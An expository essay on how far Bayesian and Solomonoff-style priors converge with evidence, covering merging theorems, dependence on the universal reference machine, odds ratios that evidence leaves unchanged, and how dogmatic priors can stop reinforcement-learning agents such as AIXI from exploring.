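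Shared evidence can even make people disagree about a claim they had agreed on. Suppose one person thinks a bank has a 10% chance of failing and another thinks 90%. Someone tosses a coin that both believe is fair and unconnected to the bank. Consider the claim that either the bank fails and the coin lands heads, or the bank survives and the coin lands tails. Both people give this claim a probability of 1/2. They then see the coin land heads. The claim is now true only if the bank fails, so their probabilities for it become 10% and 90%.

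These disagreements end when the votes are in or the bank's fate is known, so they don't refute a claim about the long run. For the long run, Nielsen and Stewart prove what they call the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law. Any prior P splits into two parts relative to another prior Q. One part is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and the other puts all its probability on something to which Q gives zero. Let δ be the share of the first part. If Q gives a positive probability to every finite string of data that P does, then according to P:

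- with probability δ, the total variation distance between them goes to 0
- with probability 1 − δ, it goes to 1

P therefore gives probability 0 to the distance settling at 0.6, or to its going up and down forever. Omar and Lena are a simple example. Omar's δ relative to Lena is 1/4. The distance between them starts at 3/4, because she is certain that the long-run share is 1/2 and he gives that a probability of 1/4. He expects the distance to fall to 0 if the coin is fair and to rise to 1 if it isn't.

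Nielsen and Stewart conclude that Bayesians can't promise consensus without assuming a good deal of agreement at the start. They deny that rationality requires absolute continuity, because nobody has said which prior everyone's prior should be absolutely continuous with respect to. The philosopher John Earman suggested that agreement on what has probability zero may help define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this would make it almost true by definition that such communities reach agreement.

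Their argument is sound, but polarisation in their sense can be harmless. Maria gives zero probability to the chance of heads being exactly 65%, so she stays at a distance of 1 forever from someone who is certain of that value. Yet if that person is right, Maria's forecasts approach 0.65, and the two will soon agree about every bet on the next few tosses. Lena is also at a distance of 1 from someone who is certain of a one-third chance of heads, but their forecasts differ by 1/6 forever.

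Kalai and Lehrer therefore studied a weaker kind of merging, which requires agreement only about a limited part of the future. This may be enough agreement if we read the universal prior as a method for predicting observations. But someone who wants to know the coin's true bias may still care whether it is exactly 0.65.

### Certainty about one's own success

In the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, agreement has probability 1 according to one of the agents, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will agree. A related theorem shows that a Bayesian agent must give probability 1 to its own posterior approaching the right answer to any question that an endless stream of data would settle. The philosopher Clark Glymour remarked in 1980 that this shows only that rational Bayesians are certain they will find the truth, not that they will find it.

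Gordon Belot, a philosopher of physics, thinks this certainty is a defect. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), he argues that the theorems prevent Bayesians from being reasonably modest about their own prospects.

Such an agent could fail in the following way. Suppose Priya wonders whether a coin will at some point start landing heads forever. She gives a probability of 1/2 to an ordinary fair coin and spreads the other 1/2 over all the sequences that end in endless heads. Someone who secretly controls the coin could show her heads until she is 90% sure that the answer is yes, then an irregular mixture until she is 90% sure that it is no, and keep repeating this. Tails keep appearing, so the answer is no, but her probability never settles. Before the first flip, she gives a total probability of zero to all the sequences that would cause this.

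Adam Elga replied in "Bayesian Humility" (2016) that the convergence theorem relies on countable additivity. Under this rule, if no two events in an infinite sequence can both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Elga argues that Bayesians who accept the rule only for finite numbers of events can be as humble as they like.

For example, an agent might give probability 1/2 to a coin always landing heads and 1/2 to a tail coming up eventually. If a tail does come up, the agent might give probability 1/2 to the first one coming on toss 1, 1/4 to toss 2, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, as countable additivity requires. If the first ten tosses land heads, the agent is then 99.9% sure that the coin always lands heads.

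Suppose instead that the first tail is equally likely to come on any toss. Each toss then has probability zero of being the first tail, and these infinitely many zeros no longer add up to 1. However many heads come up, they are no evidence against a later tail, so the agent stays at 1/2 until a tail appears. If the coin always lands heads, the agent never learns this, so it gives a probability of 1/2 to failing to learn the truth.

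This agent is certainly humble, but its humility has a serious drawback. It is sure that the first million tosses will be heads, and just as sure about the first billion, yet it gives a 50% chance that a tail will eventually come. Ruobin Gong and colleagues object more generally to the humble probabilities that Elga, and later Nielsen and Stewart, proposed. They show that these proposals allow an agent to become certain of a false hypothesis as evidence accumulates, and they deny that an agent who can be misled like this is modest.

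Stewart and Nielsen note that the merging theorems also presuppose countable additivity, so a Bayesian who gives it up for the sake of humility, in answer to Belot, can no longer use those theorems to show that different priors will merge. Elga nonetheless maintains that giving it up makes Bayesianism no more open to the charge of being too subjective.

### Computable agents and random sequences

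Absolute continuity is abstract, and it is hard to tell what two people would have to believe to satisfy it. Zaffora Blando offers an answer for agents with computable priors, meaning that a program can calculate the probability of any string as accurately as we like.

Her answer uses algorithmic randomness, the study of what makes a single infinite sequence random. A sequence is random relative to a prior if it is typical of what someone with that prior expects. For Lena, a typical sequence has equal shares of heads and tails in the long run. No sequence can obey every law that holds with probability 1, because for each particular sequence, "this is not the sequence HTTHT..." is such a law, and that sequence breaks it. Mathematicians therefore count only laws that they can state in computational terms, and their definitions of randomness differ in how many of these laws they include. Some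 definitions use gambling instead, so that a sequence is random if no computable betting strategy can win an unlimited amount on it.

Suppose two agents have priors P and Q, and every sequence that is random for Q is also random for P. Zaffora Blando shows that, under nearly all the standard definitions of randomness, Q is then absolutely continuous with respect to P, so the agent with prior Q is certain that the two will come to agree. In her view, such agents share a belief about how nature is uniform, because they expect the same statistical regularities in the data as a whole.

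The exception is a definition called weak 1-randomness. It is weak enough that a sequence can count as random for Lena even if heads and tails don't come up equally often in the long run. Two agents can agree about which sequences are random in this sense and still never merge. Zaffora Blando leaves open whether they would at least come to agree about the near future.

These results give the word "reasonable" some of the content it lacked in 2010, but they don't enlarge the set of priors that merge, since absolute continuity is already necessary. Two priors may not merge even if both are computable and give every finite string a positive probability. Lena's prior has both properties, and so does the prior of someone certain that the coin lands heads a third of the time. No sequence is random for both priors, under definitions of randomness that include the law about long-run shares, and each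 person is certain that they will never agree.

The universal prior isn't computable, so Zaffora Blando's results don't apply to it directly. But it dominates every computable prior, including Lena's, so it gives positive probability to everything she considers possible. Once we rescale it to make up for the missing probability, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. Lena should therefore be certain that a universal predictor's forecasts, based on the same coin flips, will converge with hers, and the person who expects heads a third of the time should be just as certain that they will converge with his.

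## How much experience a universal prior needs

Any two universal priors dominate each other, so by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem an agent with either prior should be certain that the two priors' forecasts will converge. Convergence could still take longer than anyone's lifetime. The 2010 defender of swamping thought that data overwhelm the original prior soon after birth. To test that claim for universal priors, we need to know how quickly the choice of reference machine stops mattering.

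The usual answer starts from Solomonoff's error bound. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter calls it the key result that justifies using Solomonoff's method on long sequences of low complexity.

### Solomonoff's error bound

Suppose a computable process μ generates the data. At each step, μ has a true probability that the next bit is 1, and the universal predictor has its own estimate. If the true probability is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.6, the squared error is 0.3², or 0.09. We average the squared error at each step over the histories that μ might produce, and then add up the averages for all steps. The bound is:

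expected total squared error ≤ K(μ) × (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 × K(μ)

Here K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the process, not for the data. Li and Teng (2026) add the errors for both possible bits in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, so their limit is twice as large.

The proof starts from domination, which implies that the predictor's total log loss exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) bits. An estimate that is wrong by d adds at least 2d² ÷ ln 2 bits, or about 2.885d², to the expected log loss. For example, estimating 0.6 for a fair coin adds about 0.0294 bits, slightly more than the minimum of 2.885 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0289. Since the total extra loss is at most K(μ) bits, the predictor's squared errors can add up to at most K(μ) ÷ 2.885.

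If the process has a 100-bit program, the total is at most about 35 over all time. That allows at most 138 estimates that are wrong by one half, or 3,465 by a tenth.

For a process that always produces the same sequence, we can count wrong guesses directly. The predictor loses at least one bit each time it gives the actual bit a probability of one half or less, so it makes at most 100 such guesses if a 100-bit program produces the sequence. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) shows that the probabilities the predictor gives to the wrong bits add up to at most K × ln 2, or about 69 here.

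No other method could do much better in general. Suppose someone chooses a random 100-bit password and repeats it forever. Any predictor will make about 50 wrong guesses on average before the password starts again. Hutter gives a counting argument that for most processes, a number of errors proportional to K is unavoidable.

### The cost of a different machine

Suppose another agent uses a different reference machine, and the compiler constant is 1,000 bits. The process that had a 100-bit program on the old machine has a program of at most 1,100 bits on the new one. The limit on the total squared error rises from about 35 to about 381.

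The extra 346 or so is a limit that doesn't grow with the amount of data, so it matters less as data accumulate. The table shows the largest typical error (the square root of the average squared error) that each bound allows.

| Observations | Typical error allowed with a 100-bit program | Typical error allowed with a 1,100-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 1 million | 0.006 | 0.02 |
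| 1 billion | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |

After 1,000 observations, the guarantee for the second agent is worthless, because always answering "one half" already ensures an error of at most 0.5. After a million observations, both agents' guarantees are good.

On this basis, Shane Legg claimed in 2009 that the reference machine matters only for very small data sets. He noted that people usually choose a machine with few states and symbols, which leaves little room to hide information in it. Many simple Turing machines can imitate one another after reading a few hundred bits, so switching machines raises the error bound by a few hundred bits at most. That is a serious problem with only a few bytes of data, but every Bayesian method depends heavily on its prior with so little data. Legg thought the difference would hardly matter with several kilobytes or more, as you would have when predicting the stock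 market or the sentences of a book.

This is a good argument about average error when the machines are simple and the predictor only observes. A 300-bit compiler constant adds about 104 to the limit on total error, or about 0.003 per observation over four kilobytes (32,000 bits). But an agent that acts may never collect the data that would correct it.

### Machines with large compiler constants

A universal machine doesn't have to be simple. An ordinary one can be changed so that it begins by reading 3,400 bits of input. If they are all 0s, it treats the rest of the input as the ordinary machine would. Otherwise it uses the rest to produce data by a contrarian rule, which gives a probability of 0.1 to whichever bit has been more common so far.

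The new machine is universal because it can run any ordinary program with 3,400 zeros added to the front. But these programs have a total prior weight of only 2^(−3400), and the contrarian rule has nearly all the rest.

Evidence will eventually correct this, but only at a limited rate. The contrarian rule always gives the actual bit a probability of at least 0.1, so each observation can improve the odds for the ordinary programs by at most a factor of ten, or 3.32 bits. After 1,000 observations they have gained at most 3,322 bits, and their share of the weight is still no more than about 2^(−78). So for its first 1,000 observations, an agent using this machine expects whichever bit has appeared less often so far, no matter what it sees.

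A longer string of zeros would make the contrarian rule last longer. We could also replace that rule with any other computable rule that never gives a probability of zero. So for any amount of data chosen in advance, some universal machine yields almost any predictions we like. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) notes that a sufficiently poor choice of machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large. Hutter accepts that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical compiler can be arbitrary.

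Enough data from a computable process will make the predictions of any two machines agree, but how much is enough depends on the machines. For some, a human lifetime of data is too little. The 2010 claim that experience outweighs an agent's prior soon after birth is therefore false for universal priors in general, though it could be true for the simple machines that Legg had in mind.

### Errors that come late

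Legg also wrote that a predictor with a different simple machine needs to see only a few more bytes before its predictions are essentially optimal. This doesn't follow from the bound, which limits the total error but not when the errors happen.

Suppose the true sequence is all 1s, and a rival program prints a billion 1s followed by endless 0s. On an ordinary machine, the rival is longer because it must specify the number one billion. But we can build a universal machine on which the rival takes 10 bits and the true program takes 1,010. The two programs agree for a billion steps, so after a billion observations the odds are still 2^1000 to 1 in favour of the rival. If no other program has much weight, the predictor will then be almost certain that the next bit is 0. Its squared error at that step is nearly 1, which is consistent with the bound of 350 on its total squared error.

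A machine with a hundred rivals, with lengths of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 1,000 bits, would use up more of the allowance. The shortest rival departs from the truth after one billion steps, the next after two billion, and so on until the last departs after a hundred billion. At each departure, the predictor assigns 99.9% probability to the wrong bit. An agent with this machine could make 99 billion observations, predict nearly all of them correctly, and still be about to make another bad mistake.

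The last mistake can also come extremely late. A program of about 200 bits can print 1s for BB(16) steps before it prints a 0, and a machine could give that program more prior weight than the true one.

Hutter agrees that bounds on the total give "no guarantee on the next instance". Even with an ordinary machine, forecasts are slightly worse at certain times. After a long run of 1s, the predictor gives a 0 a higher probability when the length of the run has a short description. If each 1 records a day the world survives, the predictor gives the end of the world a higher probability on day 2^20 than on a typical day around then. Hutter finds this odd but not completely absurd, because people did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000. The probability of a 0 can't be high very often, since the total of these probabilities is limited. He adds that we rarely know exactly when a sequence began,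 and averaging over the possible starting dates smooths out the peaks.

Some authors worry about rival hypotheses that describe intelligent agents who choose when to mislead the predictor. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* expects such hypotheses to make different predictions from the correct one only late, so that long observation would not expose them.

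There is a bound on future errors that depends on how much we can learn about the process from the data so far. In Hutter's example, every observation is the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The bound on total errors allows nearly a million, but once the predictor has seen the picture, a very short program can produce the later observations by copying it, so the bound on future errors is small. The bound on future errors doesn't help with the billion-step rival. We can't tell from a billion 1s whether a 0 will follow, and on the machine we built, the true program can still take about 1,000 bits to specify after we have seen the 1s.

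### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the universal prior usually reply to the objection that its predictions depend on the machine by saying that all universal priors agree in the long run. When critics object that no computer can calculate the prior, defenders reply that a computer can approximate it. In 2022, the philosopher Sven Neth argued that these two replies don't work together. Sterkenburg also uses this argument against approximation as an ideal.

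Universal priors agree in the long run because they all give every computable sequence a positive probability. By Putnam's argument, any computable prior gives some computable sequence a probability of zero. Two computable approximations to a universal prior can assign zero to different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that they will ever agree.

Laplace's rule can serve as an example of an approximation, since any computable method counts as one for some choice of machine and limit on computation. Suppose the data are 101010..., and compare Laplace's rule with a predictor that starts with half its weight on that rule and half on the program for this sequence. Laplace's rule gives the first ten bits a probability of 1/2,772, so after those bits the second predictor assigns a probability of more than 99.9% to the pattern continuing. As shown earlier, Laplace's rule never gives the actual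 next bit of this sequence a probability above one half, so the gap between the two predictors never closes.

We could restrict ourselves to approximations that assign probability zero to the same sequences. But they would all have to rule out the same computable sequences from the start, and the universal prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

An agent might also say that its real probabilities are the uncomputable ones, and that it only uses approximations to estimate them. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if an agent could have such probabilities. He doubts that a physical agent can, because it seems able to represent and act on only a computable prior.

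The dilemma concerns an unlimited future, but a lifetime is finite. Two computers that approximate the same universal prior will bring their forecasts for the first million observations as close together as we like if they calculate for long enough. So Neth's argument doesn't show that they must disagree within a lifetime. However, no general method can determine when they have calculated for long enough.

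Li and Teng calculate how much harm a small approximation error can do. Suppose a trained predictor's total expected log loss, on data drawn from the ideal mixture, exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits. Then the predictor's total squared error in an environment of complexity K is at most of the order of K + η × 2^K. If η = 0.001, the second term is about 1 when K = 10 and about 10^27 when K = 100.

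These large errors can happen. Suppose a history has probability 2^(−40) under the mixture, and the predictor answers "one half" for the 1.1 billion steps after it. This adds at most one bit of loss per step, but the history is so improbable that the expected loss rises by only about 0.001 bits. In an environment that always produces this history, the predictor makes more than a billion uninformed predictions. Li and Teng prove that for infinitely many environments, some approximation does roughly as badly as their bound allows. But averaged over environments by their prior weights, the harm is only of the order of η.

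Their result is also consistent with Neth's. Any predictor that meets their condition indefinitely has finite total error in every computable environment. By Putnam's argument, no computable predictor achieves that, so a computer can meet the condition only for a limited number of steps.

### Sequences on which predictors fail

Even without approximation, predictors that agree with probability 1 can keep disagreeing on some sequences. Sterkenburg reports that for any two of Solomonoff's predictors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. These sequences must be uncomputable, since both predictors eventually get every computable sequence right.

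The two predictors can keep disagreeing about the next bit even though domination keeps their probabilities for all the data within a fixed factor of each other. The ratio between those probabilities can move up and down forever within its limits, for example between 1 and 2. If it keeps moving in large enough steps, the predictors keep giving the next bit different probabilities.

Hutter and Muchnik, in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* (2004), show that some universal priors fail to converge to the truth even on some sequences that are random for the true process. (As before, a random sequence obeys every law of a certain computational kind that holds with probability 1.) They also construct mixtures that aren't universal but do converge to the truth on every random sequence. The failures still have a total probability of zero under the true process,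 so an agent has no practical reason to fear them. But they mean that a defender of universal priors in general can promise convergence only with probability 1, not on every random sequence.

Partly regular data create a more practical problem. In a sequence such as 00 11 00 00 11, the second bit of each pair copies the first. If fair coin tosses determine the first bits, the whole process is computable and Solomonoff's bound applies. But the first bits might follow no computable process. Earlier work showed that even then the predictor's errors on the copied bits shrink to zero, but it did not establish how fast.

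*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) shows that for some computable patterns of this general kind, the sum of the errors is infinite. The sum of the squared errors is finite, but the paper's upper bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. For a 20-bit program, that bound could be around a million, whereas Solomonoff's bound for a complete process with a 20-bit program is about 7. Most of what people learn from experience is regularities in data they otherwise can't predict, so Solomonoff's bound may make learning look faster than it is.

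### What would make a machine natural

Legg's claim depends on having a reason to exclude machines like the contrarian one. Counting states and symbols gives part of a reason, but it measures simplicity in one notation for machines, which someone has to choose.

According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in the field usually regard the choice of universal machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every such machine. This is a sensible way to do mathematics, but an agent can't use it to work out what to expect tomorrow, because for any finite data there are universal machines that give opposite predictions.

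Müller, who later developed algorithmic idealism, tried to remove the need to choose a universal machine in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2006). He hoped to find a natural probability distribution over universal machines that gives bad machines much less weight than good ones. A string's probability would then be the weighted average of its probabilities under all the machines.

The weights are hard to justify. Young proves that if a program can approximate them from below, an average of universal priors is just another universal prior, so such averaging is the same as choosing one machine. Young proposes starting with weights on the machines and updating them on earlier data sets, so that machines that predicted well count for more. Experience then helps choose the machine, but the starting weights must still be chosen.

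Hutter recommends putting all our scientific knowledge in front of a short sequence before predicting it, and treating the whole as one long sequence. If that knowledge takes up a billion bits, a compiler constant of 1,000 bits is small. This should work against the contrarian machine, whose rule would have failed long ago. It doesn't work against a program that fits all of that knowledge but predicts wrongly from tomorrow on, and Hutter claims only that the results will depend less on which "reasonable" machine we choose.

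Sterkenburg thinks an argument for a natural machine has to come from outside Solomonoff's theory, because the theory's reason for using any universal machine is that its predictor succeeds in all computable environments, which is true of every universal machine. He suspects any such argument will really be an argument for particular assumptions about the data.

One argument for choosing the ordinary machine is that it risks much less. It might need only 100 bits to imitate the contrarian machine, in which case its log loss can never be more than 100 bits higher. The contrarian machine's log loss can be up to 3,400 bits higher than the ordinary machine's.

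But suppose we replace the contrarian rule with a table of a million random bits, which the machine prints unless its input starts with 3,400 zeros. The same argument now favours the machine with the table, because it also never does more than 3,400 bits worse than the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine would do about a million bits worse if the data matched the table. We would still reject the machine with the table because we don't expect the data to match a random table, which is already a belief about the data.

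## Differences between priors that evidence does not remove

No evidence can raise a hypothesis from a prior of zero, and an updateless agent keeps its original weights whatever it sees. But differences between priors can also last forever when agents update in the ordinary way and give every computable hypothesis a nonzero prior.

### Hypotheses that predict the same observations

To compare two hypotheses, we can write out Bayes' rule for each and divide. The total probability of the evidence cancels:

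posterior of A ÷ posterior of B = (prior of A ÷ prior of B) × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

If A and B give the evidence the same probability, the last fraction is 1 and the ratio between them doesn't change. If they agree about every observation the agent could ever make, the ratio never changes. Both may become more probable as other hypotheses drop out, but they rise in proportion. (Programs that differ only after a billion steps keep their ratio until then.)

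Because the universe is expanding, light from a sufficiently distant galaxy will never reach us. Suppose program A computes a universe that contains such a galaxy, and program B computes the same universe without it. B needs an extra instruction to leave the galaxy out. If that instruction takes 50 bits, A has 2^50 times as much weight as B, and our observations will never change that ratio because both programs predict the same ones. On another reference machine, B could be 50 bits shorter than A, and an agent using that machine would always consider B far more probable.

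As with UDASSA's weights, compiler constants limit how far the two agents' ratios can differ, but the limit doesn't shrink as data come in. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't show that the ratios converge either, because it covers only events in the data that the agents share. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) points out that when a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally, its posterior concentrates on environments indistinguishable from the true one, but generally not on the true one.

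On the world reading, this is a permanent disagreement about a fact, and it can affect what people should do. Suppose a ship carrying colonists will soon be so far away that no signal from it can ever reach us. One hypothesis is that the ship carries on as usual, and another is that it vanishes as soon as we lose contact. We will observe the same things either way, but we have to decide now whether to pay for supplies that the colonists will need later. We can get the probability that anyone will be there to use them only from the prior.

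On the predictive reading, the ratio has no effect. Suppose two forecasters always agree and have weights of 0.3 and 0.1. If both give rain a probability of 0.7, they contribute 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.4 × 0.7, to the mixture's forecast. Swapping their weights, or replacing them with a single forecaster of weight 0.4, would never change the mixture's forecasts. The bound on log loss that Sterkenburg derives is also the same however we divide the 0.4. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a view of this kind, which treats the mixture as an effective way to combine predictions without assuming that any component is true. Someone who takes this view has no reason to dispute the ratio, but the view also doesn't help them decide what to do about the supplies.

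### The constant ratio of odds

Evidence that does distinguish between hypotheses can still leave a difference between two people's priors in place. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. If we let B be the claim that A is false, the equation above becomes:

posterior odds = prior odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true

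Two people who agree on the last factor multiply their odds by the same number, so the ratio of their odds never changes. The table compares someone who starts at 0.5 with someone who starts at 0.01.

| How many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.01 | Difference in probability | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 99 |
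| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 99 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.503 | 0.49 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 99 |

The difference in probability grows at first and then shrinks towards zero. Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin has two heads and the alternative is that it is fair. Each head doubles the odds, so seven heads multiply them by 128. The doubter therefore always stays about seven heads behind the other person, but this delay matters less as both approach certainty.

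The philosopher Alexander Pruss thinks people overlook a difference between priors that evidence leaves unchanged. In *Priors don't wash out*, Pruss (2012) recalls being taught as a graduate student that priors wash out as evidence comes in, which he calls false or at least deeply misleading. In his example, Sam initially gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.1 and Jennifer gives it 0.9. By the time the same evidence has brought Sam to 0.999, Jennifer is at 0.999988. Although these numbers are close, Sam still thinks the hypothesis is about 81 times as likely to be false as Jennifer does. Pruss prefers to measure probabilities by the logarithm of the odds, as Alan Turing did, and on that scale the gap between Sam and Jennifer is always about 4.39.

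One commenter replied that the obvious way to compare two probabilities is to subtract one from the other, and that this difference does go to zero. Pruss answered that 0.50 and 0.55 are much closer together than 0.95 and 1. He asked whether a hydrogen atom is closer in size to his big toe, which is about two inches larger, than he is to someone four inches taller. The commenter readily said yes. Pruss conceded that which kind of difference is significant is a judgement call.

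They also agreed that differences in probability disappear only as people approach 0 or 1, and that a lot of evidence may not bring them there if it points both ways. The commenter added that for any fixed amount of evidence, there are priors it won't wash out. Another reader had always taken washing out to mean something weaker, that the evidence moves everyone in the same direction and eventually puts them on the same side of 0.5. Sam and Jennifer end up on the same side once the evidence favours one answer by more than 9 to 1.

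Forecasts can converge even though the ratio between two people's odds stays constant. Maria and Tom, who had different priors about a coin's bias, came to agree about the next toss, but Tom's odds for a bias very close to 0.5 over one very close to 0.7 are still about 5,000 times Maria's. After enough tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, both give so little probability to a bias near 0.5 that this difference in odds has no visible effect on their forecasts.

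Whether the remaining gap affects a decision depends on the stakes. Suppose the hypothesis in the table is that a dam is sound, and two engineers have reached probabilities of 0.999999 and 0.9999. A collapse would cost $1 billion, and reinforcing the dam costs $20,000. The first engineer's expected loss from leaving the dam alone is about $1,000, and the second's is about $100,000. So the second engineer should reinforce it and the first shouldn't, although both are practically certain that it is sound.

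If they then see evidence that favours soundness by another factor of 1,000, their expected losses fall to about $1 and $99, and they agree to leave the dam alone. Enough evidence in one direction will end a disagreement like this for any fixed stakes, but there are always stakes large enough that they would still disagree after a given amount of evidence. The difference between two probabilities is therefore a reasonable measure of disagreement about ordinary bets, while their ratio matters more for unlikely disasters.

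### Agents that choose their own data

So far, both people have seen the same evidence whatever they believed. When an agent can act, its actions partly determine what it observes, and its prior influences which actions it chooses. Two agents with different priors can therefore start in the same situation and end up with different data.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that we can picture as a machine with two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 1/2. The right lever gives 0 until some unknown step, and then gives 1 forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the right lever always giving 0, and spreads the other 1/2 over the possible steps at which the 1s could start, with earlier steps more likely. Each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before it.

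At the start, there is a 1/4 chance that the right lever already pays. Trying it once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for always pulling the left one. But suppose the agent tries the right lever at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will never pay is now 102/103. Trying it again at any later step is worth less than 0.46, so the agent never does, even if the right lever starts to pay at step 101.

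A second agent starts with only a 1% probability that the right lever never pays. After the same failure at step 100, this probability rises to about 51%. By step 300, trying the lever again is worth about 0.63, so the agent has good reason to try it and can discover that it pays. Both agents had the same evidence up to step 100, but only the second went on to collect the evidence that would have settled their disagreement.

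### The dogmatic prior

An agent with a less sensible prior may never explore. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how to build a universal prior that makes AIXI follow almost any fixed policy.

AIXI's reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the weighted average of the future rewards that AIXI expects from it, so it also lies between 0 and 1. The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture and any policy that a program can compute, such as "always pull the left lever". It then adds an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first departure from the policy, this environment gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new prior is:

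1/2 × punishing environment + ε/2 × ordinary mixture

Here ε is a small positive number. The result is still a universal prior, because every environment in the ordinary mixture keeps a positive weight.

Suppose ε is 0.01. The punishing environment then has 1/1.01 of the total weight, or about 99%. While AIXI follows the policy, both parts of the prior give every observation the same probability, so this share never changes, just as the ratio never changed for the undetectable galaxy. AIXI could settle the question with a single pull of the right lever, but it expects that pull to be a terrible mistake. The value of departing from the policy is at most 0 from the punishing environment and 1 from the ordinary mixture:

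99.01% × 0 + 0.99% × 1 = 0.0099

If AIXI expects the left lever to keep giving a reward of 0.1, it will pull that lever forever, even if the right lever gives 1. It stops only if it expects a value of about 0.01 or less from continuing. AIXI can also keep following a bad policy for predicting a sequence, and might get only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random.

This prior gives every computable environment a positive weight, so it shows, as Lena's did, that avoiding zeros isn't enough to ensure learning. It also shows that Legg's defence of simple reference machines doesn't carry over from prediction to action. The contrarian machine of the last section needed 3,400 extra bits to run ordinary programs. Leike and Hutter calculate that a machine with the dogmatic prior needs at most −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits in this example. Seven bits is negligible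 as a bound on bad predictions, but here it is enough to keep an agent from ever trying the better lever.

While AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value still converges to the true value. It predicts the left lever's reward correctly and is wrong only about the lever it never pulls.

The construction relies on the ordinary mixture being one of the environments in the class, which could be seen as a technicality. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version that doesn't rely on this. In that version, each environment has a twin with much more weight, which behaves the same way until the agent departs from the policy and then punishes the agent forever.

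### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average value across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI, which people have described as the most intelligent agent possible, gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. But Leike and Hutter prove that with a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses a different prior. If the measure uses a certain universal prior, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as possible.

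AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every policy has this property. Given any policy and a rival, we can find a point where they choose different actions, and build an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever after the first policy's choice and 0 forever after the rival's. The rival therefore can't do at least as well in every environment.

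Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal machine. They regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but have no general way to exclude them. We could require short translators to and from some standard machine, but we would still have to choose the standard, and the 7-bit example suggests that this requirement might not exclude many machines.

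These results depend on environments in which a mistake can be permanent. If the agent can always get from any state to any other, and plans further ahead as time goes on, ordinary Bayesian planning becomes optimal in the long run for a standard class of environments.

### Forced exploration and its price

An obvious fix is to make the agent explore even when its prior implies that it shouldn't, for example by pulling a random lever now and then. But Cohen and colleagues note that if the agent does this less and less often, it may miss features of the environment that appear only at very rare moments.

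An agent using BayesExp explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and this threshold falls over time. The average gap between the agent's value and the best value still available shrinks to zero for any choice of universal machine. To achieve this, the agent must sometimes take actions that it believes will very probably be extremely damaging or dangerous.

A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. With the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in a hundred comes from the ordinary mixture. Eventually the agent draws an environment where the right lever pays more, pulls it, and learns that the threat was empty. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best available value goes to zero.

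They add that this guarantee gives the agent no reason to avoid traps. If the threat is real, the agent ends up in hell, where all actions are equally bad, so it counts as acting optimally. Thompson sampling can also be wasteful. Suppose one lever pays 0.99, one of 1,000 others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 steps, a Bayesian agent that only pulls the first lever earns 10 less than it would by always pulling the best one. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers on average before it finds the best one, so it loses about 500.

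Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result about agents whose value is certain to approach the best available in every computable environment. Such an agent must try everything over and over. If it gave up on some course of action, it would do badly in a computable environment where one more attempt leads to maximal reward forever. But if some course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 23,000. The agent will therefore end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning unable to reach anything that could destroy it. The proof assumes that the real environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever.

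One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing out. That was sensible, and the paper says the same of AIXI when AIXI decides that more exploration isn't worth the risk. So the dogmatic agent's fault lies in its prior, which put 99% of the weight on a threat for no good reason, and not simply in leaving that threat untested.

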